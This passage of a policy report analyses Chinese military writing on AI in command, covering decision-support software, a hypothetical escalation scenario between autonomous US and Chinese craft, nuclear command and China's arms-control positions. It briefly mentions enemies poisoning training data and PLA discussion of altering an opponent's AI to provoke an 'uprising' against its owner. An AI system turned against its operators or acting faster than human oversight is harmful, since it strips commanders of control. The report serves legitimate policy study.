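| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | up 1.4 points |

The shares in the last row assume that every article in the second group also belongs to the first, which seems safe because Lim describes the second group as a subset of articles on AI and command. If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, about 117 articles would have affirmed the commander's authority in 2025, instead of 153. So about two-thirds of the increase came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, and one-third from writers affirming that authority more often. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the share of them that affirmed the commander's authority rose only a little.

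Lim sorted the articles by combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility", rather than by hand. This method treats a passing sentence in a long article about drones the same as a full argument about command, and it could also pick up a description of American policy. Lim therefore presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, not as a close reading of each article.

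The repetition could reflect a firm policy. *PLA Daily* is the Central Military Commission's own newspaper, and the commission has allowed the same message to appear for eight years while its interest in AI grew. Lim takes this as evidence of institutional commitment, though not of sincerity. The repetition could also reflect officers' fear that software will take over their jobs or that juniors will defer to it, since an article defending the commander's authority also defends the officer corps. Lim found that the articles justify human command in military terms, such as responsibility on the battlefield, more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. This finding is about equally consistent with either explanation.

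The PLA could keep its promise that humans will have final authority and still automate most decisions to fire. A person "on the loop", who supervises a system and can override it, has final authority. So did the commanders Chen imagined in 2016, though they took no part in individual combat decisions.

### A commander approves a strike

Kania asked whether a human who approves a strike is really in the loop if machine learning has processed most of the intelligence behind it. She asked this about American forces, but the question applies equally to Chinese ones.

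Suppose satellites and drones photograph 10,000 vehicles in a day. Software marks 20 of them as probable missile launchers, ranks them and shows a commander the top five, each with a cropped image and a confidence score. The commander rejects one and approves strikes on the other four. By the usual definition, a human is in the loop because a person approved every strike.

A clear image and a few minutes may be enough for the commander to notice that the software has mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher. But the commander will not be shown a launcher that the software never marked, or a crowd just outside the cropped image. An enemy who corrupted the data could also change the target list without interfering with the approval step. Kania warned that an error or deliberate corruption in such a system could undermine human decisions in risky or destabilizing ways. She pointed out that most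 of the debate about human control had been about autonomous weapons instead.

Staff officers have always filtered the intelligence that commanders see, so no commander has ever had complete control. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a vehicle is on the list and what was left off. Some AI systems can't provide reliable explanations, and one faulty model can repeat the same mistake at every headquarters that uses it.

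Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, writes that human agency in such systems is "not displaced, but it is conditioned", because the software has shaped the choices before anyone makes one. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the US Defense Department to judge AI by how far humans keep control of the whole process, rather than by where the human stands in the loop. For example, a ship's gun that fires by itself, but only at fast incoming objects and only after the captain switches it on, may be under closer human control than a strike that a commander approves in ten seconds from a ranked list.

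Some Chinese writers have recognized the problem. Kania cites a January 2022 *PLA Daily* article by Nie Xiaoli and Wang Zhe on the "cocoon room effect" (茧房效应), in which algorithms feed people more and more of the same kind of information until they lose sight of everything else. Commanders short of time are especially vulnerable. A rule that a human must approve every shot would restrict almost none of the PLA's decision-support software. Watson notes that such software is central to what Chinese strategists mean by intelligentized warfare, and many of the PLA's procurement requests in 2023 and 2024 were for it.

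## Escalation risk and the prospects for arms control

In a crisis between China and the United States, a commander who trusted faulty software could start a war. Analysts use the term "inadvertent escalation" for a conflict that intensifies without either side intending it, and they describe four ways military AI could cause this.

Commanders may feel pressure to act before the enemy's faster system does. Kania warned in 2017 that the urge to automate weapons, and even command, to outpace an opponent would raise the risk of "momentum-driven escalation". The two sides' algorithms may also react to each other in ways that neither side's engineers foresaw. Kania thought differences in training data alone could cause this. People may make decisions using data that is wrong or that an enemy has altered. Kania found PLA strategists already discussing how to attack an opponent's AI by jamming it,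 damaging it with microwave weapons or changing its procedures to set off an "uprising" against its owner. Finally, each side may build faster and less tested systems because of what it believes the other is building.

### How a crisis could get out of hand

Suppose American and Chinese planners have spent years reading the other country's articles about machine-speed command. Each side buys faster systems in case the other already has them. Because of this arms race, both fleets go to sea with software that reacts in under a second and that nobody has tested against the other side's.

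In a hypothetical crisis, China holds a naval exercise near Taiwan, and American ships monitor it. When a Chinese drone comes close to an uncrewed American boat, the boat's software switches on a targeting radar. The drone's software treats the radar as a threat and calls in more drones, so the boat starts jamming their signals. If each program responds within half a second, they complete ten moves in five seconds, before an operator has made one decision. Nobody has fired, but to each headquarters the other side now appears to be preparing an attack.

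At the Chinese headquarters, a program trained mainly on exercises estimates a 90 per cent chance that an American strike is coming, because in the exercises jamming always came just before a strike. An enemy or a third party could have produced the same figure by tampering with the data. The commander also knows that American missiles could destroy his coastal radars within ten minutes. Rather than wait and perhaps lose them, he fires first, ordering a strike on a ship.

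In the scenario, a person decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the war. A ban on autonomous weapons might not have covered the drones and boats, since they only manoeuvred and jammed. A call between the two headquarters, or an agreed distance between uncrewed craft, would probably have helped more. The scenario depends on several things going wrong at once, and a real commander might well choose to wait.

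### Flash wars and false alarms

Chinese authors recognize these dangers, though it isn't always clear whether they are warning about a development or recommending it. An example is the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper for the Stanley Center, an American policy organization. The association predicts that hypersonic weapons and massed attacks by intelligent weapons will bring an "era of flash wars", in which autonomous fighting between machines "might be the only way out".

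That passage comes in a section on the military uses of AI, before the section on the problems AI raises. The association goes on to say that humans remain the ultimate decision makers and that the hardest task is making sure they can take over at any time. The endnote cites Chen Hanghui, apparently the officer behind the idea of a battlefield singularity, and Ulrike Franke's 2018 article "Flash Wars" for the European Council on Foreign Relations. The phrase seems to be European, so it is weak evidence of specifically Chinese thinking.

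In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translate a wider selection of passages by Chinese academics, PLA researchers and policy experts. They did the work for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. One author warns that people will find it hard to intervene when an intelligent early-warning system raises a false alarm. Another describes how an opponent could contaminate such a system's training data to make it misidentify what it detects. Others worry that AI will leave less time for decisions or set off an arms race.

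Su and Yuan find Chinese opinion divided on whether AI makes war between nuclear powers more likely overall, since better surveillance could also reduce the fear of a surprise attack. They chose the passages in their collection to illustrate particular points, so it can't show how common each view is. Some of the ideas are borrowed. For example, two PLA analysts based their list of nuclear uses for AI on a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. Still, the collection shows that Chinese specialists have considered the risks.

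### AI in nuclear command

Chinese writing on nuclear weapons is mostly about what other countries might do. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Jingdong Yuan (2026) finds very little public information about how far China has brought AI into its own nuclear command, though the PLA clearly follows American and Russian work. In his discussion of the risks, Yuan cites an article on AI's effects on nuclear weapons published by the Chinese Institute of Command and Control in May 2025.

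Chinese analysts worry mainly that American AI will become good enough at finding China's missile launchers and submarines to threaten its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They worry much less about letting a machine launch missiles. If China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States could find and destroy 60 of them, 40 would be left to retaliate. If AI raised the number destroyed to 95, only five would be left, and missile defences might stop their missiles. China would then have reason to build more weapons or to launch them sooner, even if no American leader planned to strike first.

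Conventional and nuclear forces may also share bases, missiles or command systems, a problem known as entanglement. In the imagined crisis, the United States might answer the attack on its ship by bombing a command centre without knowing that it also served nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders could mistake this for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces and feel they had to launch the missiles before they were destroyed.

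Most of the experts in these studies want humans to keep the final decision. Su and Yuan describe this as a general consensus in unofficial writing, and Jingdong Yuan reports that trust in AI for nuclear command remains fairly low. One author in their collection calls a more autonomous nuclear launcher technically achievable, but cites reliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's own lack of trust as obstacles. In the 2020 Brookings Institution paper *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania considers it "all but certain" that Xi Jinping will stay in the loop for nuclear decisions.

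In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account that Yuan quotes. The statement covers the decision but not the warning software that might inform it, so a leader could order a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system without breaching its wording.

### Kania's alternative to a ban

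Kania's 2017 recommendations dealt more with accidents and misunderstandings than with banning weapons. She wanted the Pentagon to set up a working group of military and technical experts, including some from companies and national laboratories. The group would study how either side's AI could fail or be manipulated by an enemy, and how that might affect a crisis. She also called for a formal process to test AI's reliability before it was fielded, and for work on "circuit breakers" that would stop a system when it went wrong.

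Third, she proposed that the Pentagon consider supporting unofficial dialogue with China. In Track 2 talks, academics and former officials meet without speaking for their governments, while Track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. She thought a ban on "killer robots" was probably infeasible because great powers would not give up capabilities they considered critical, and militaries would follow any new norms unevenly. But they might still cooperate against dangers they all wanted to avoid.

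These proposals fit the imagined crisis better than a ban. Testing, for example, might have shown that the headquarters program was overconfident. But neither side can test its software against programs that the other keeps secret, so talks would have to cover how uncrewed craft behave when they meet. Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held regular unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, but Yuan describes official contact on nuclear matters as very limited.

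### What China has offered to ban

In December 2016, before Kania's report came out, China submitted a paper to a UN review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and called for international law to regulate fully autonomous weapons. Kania found this position encouraging but doubted that it would guide the PLA.

In April 2018 the Chinese delegation went further and said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined them by five characteristics, which Kania examined in her Brookings paper. The table applies these criteria to an imaginary drone that searches an area for enemy radars, attacks them without human approval and obeys an order to return.

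| China's 2018 criterion | Does the drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes, it can kill a radar's crew |
| No human intervention or control during the entire task | No, an operator can call it back |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it attacks only radars |
| It learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No, its software stays the same |

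The US Defense Department would class this drone as autonomous, because it selects and attacks targets without further human help. It would be legal under the Chinese definition, which Kania reads as requiring a weapon to have all the characteristics at once. She points out that no military seems to want a weapon it can't stop, and that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The proposal would also have let states develop such weapons, since it banned only their use.

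Later Chinese statements put more weight on human control without closing this gap. In a 2021 position paper, China said that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time. In a July 2022 working paper, which Su and Yuan quote, it said that "acceptable" autonomous weapons could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they were always under human control. China repeated in a November 2025 white paper that weapons must remain under human control, and in March 2026 its defence ministry called for human primacy.

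China has been less willing to sign other countries' texts. It declined to join declarations from the international REAIM summits on responsible military AI, including one in February 2026 that the United States also turned down.

In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the CCW's members agreed to start work on rules for AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members promised instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. They are supposed to develop the rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

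Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, places China with Iran and European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, rather than among the main opponents. This support may not extend to a binding treaty, since the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement. It also doesn't specify which weapons China wanted the protocol to cover.

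### Whether the diplomacy is insincere

Some PLA authors want AI to have command authority in air and missile defence, while Chinese diplomats call for human control and a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In her Brookings paper, Kania comes close to calling the diplomacy a deception. She writes that it has contradicted China's apparent activities, and suggests that China wanted to appear to support the campaign for a ban while it went on developing a broad range of autonomous weapons. She links this to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare".

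The difference in tone may instead arise because the statements come from different institutions. The foreign ministry issued the 2021 position paper, while officers and military academics write the articles, which often disagree and don't bind anyone. When Kania wrote in 2020, the PLA had no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so the diplomats had no known military policy to contradict. This explains only some of the difference, because *PLA Daily* and the defence ministry also endorse human control.

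The narrow definition is a better explanation. A missile-defence system that fires by itself but that an officer can switch off is consistent with the PLA proposals and would fall outside the ban the diplomats support. China could keep its promise without giving up any weapon it is known to want. The PLA's articles therefore don't show that China's diplomats are lying, though the diplomats may have chosen the definition precisely because it would require China to give up nothing.

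Drone exports are stronger evidence for Kania's suspicion. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". A month earlier, China had told the UN that a binding agreement was needed to prevent "automated killing by machines". But an advertisement doesn't prove what a drone can do, and a buyer could presumably still call the drone back.

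### What outsiders could verify

If China were insincere, other countries would need to verify its compliance with any ban, which is very hard to do for autonomy. Kania notes that it is hard to tell from a weapon's appearance whether it is remotely controlled or autonomous. Even an inspector who read its code could not know what software the army would load the next day. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association also cites the difficulty of defining the technology and monitoring compliance, and it considers an "algorithm-control agreement" unlikely while relations between the great powers are poor.

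PLA officers should take part in the talks if the problem is that Chinese diplomats and officers speak separately. In that case, a published PLA rule on testing and human control would be more useful than another foreign ministry paper. If the problem is how China defines the weapons it has offered to ban, inspectors would have almost nothing to inspect, because no military is known to want those weapons. The states working on the Geneva instrument would first have to agree on which weapons it covers. They could also limit observable behaviour, such as how close uncrewed craft may come to another country's ships.

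An agreement limited to nuclear command has better prospects under all three explanations. Outsiders can't inspect how either country would order a nuclear strike, but neither leader has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine, so a promise not to do so depends less on trust. Yuan recommends extending the existing promises to all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He also wants binding agreements to keep AI from playing any role in decisions on nuclear use. Such a ban would be much harder to define, because software that sorts satellite images for signs of a missile launch already plays some role.

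An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command would not address China's main fear, because the United States could still use AI to find China's launchers. China has proposed a separate ban on using AI-enabled weapons against another country's strategic assets. That ban would still allow the surveillance, so China would have to trust the United States not to act on what it found.
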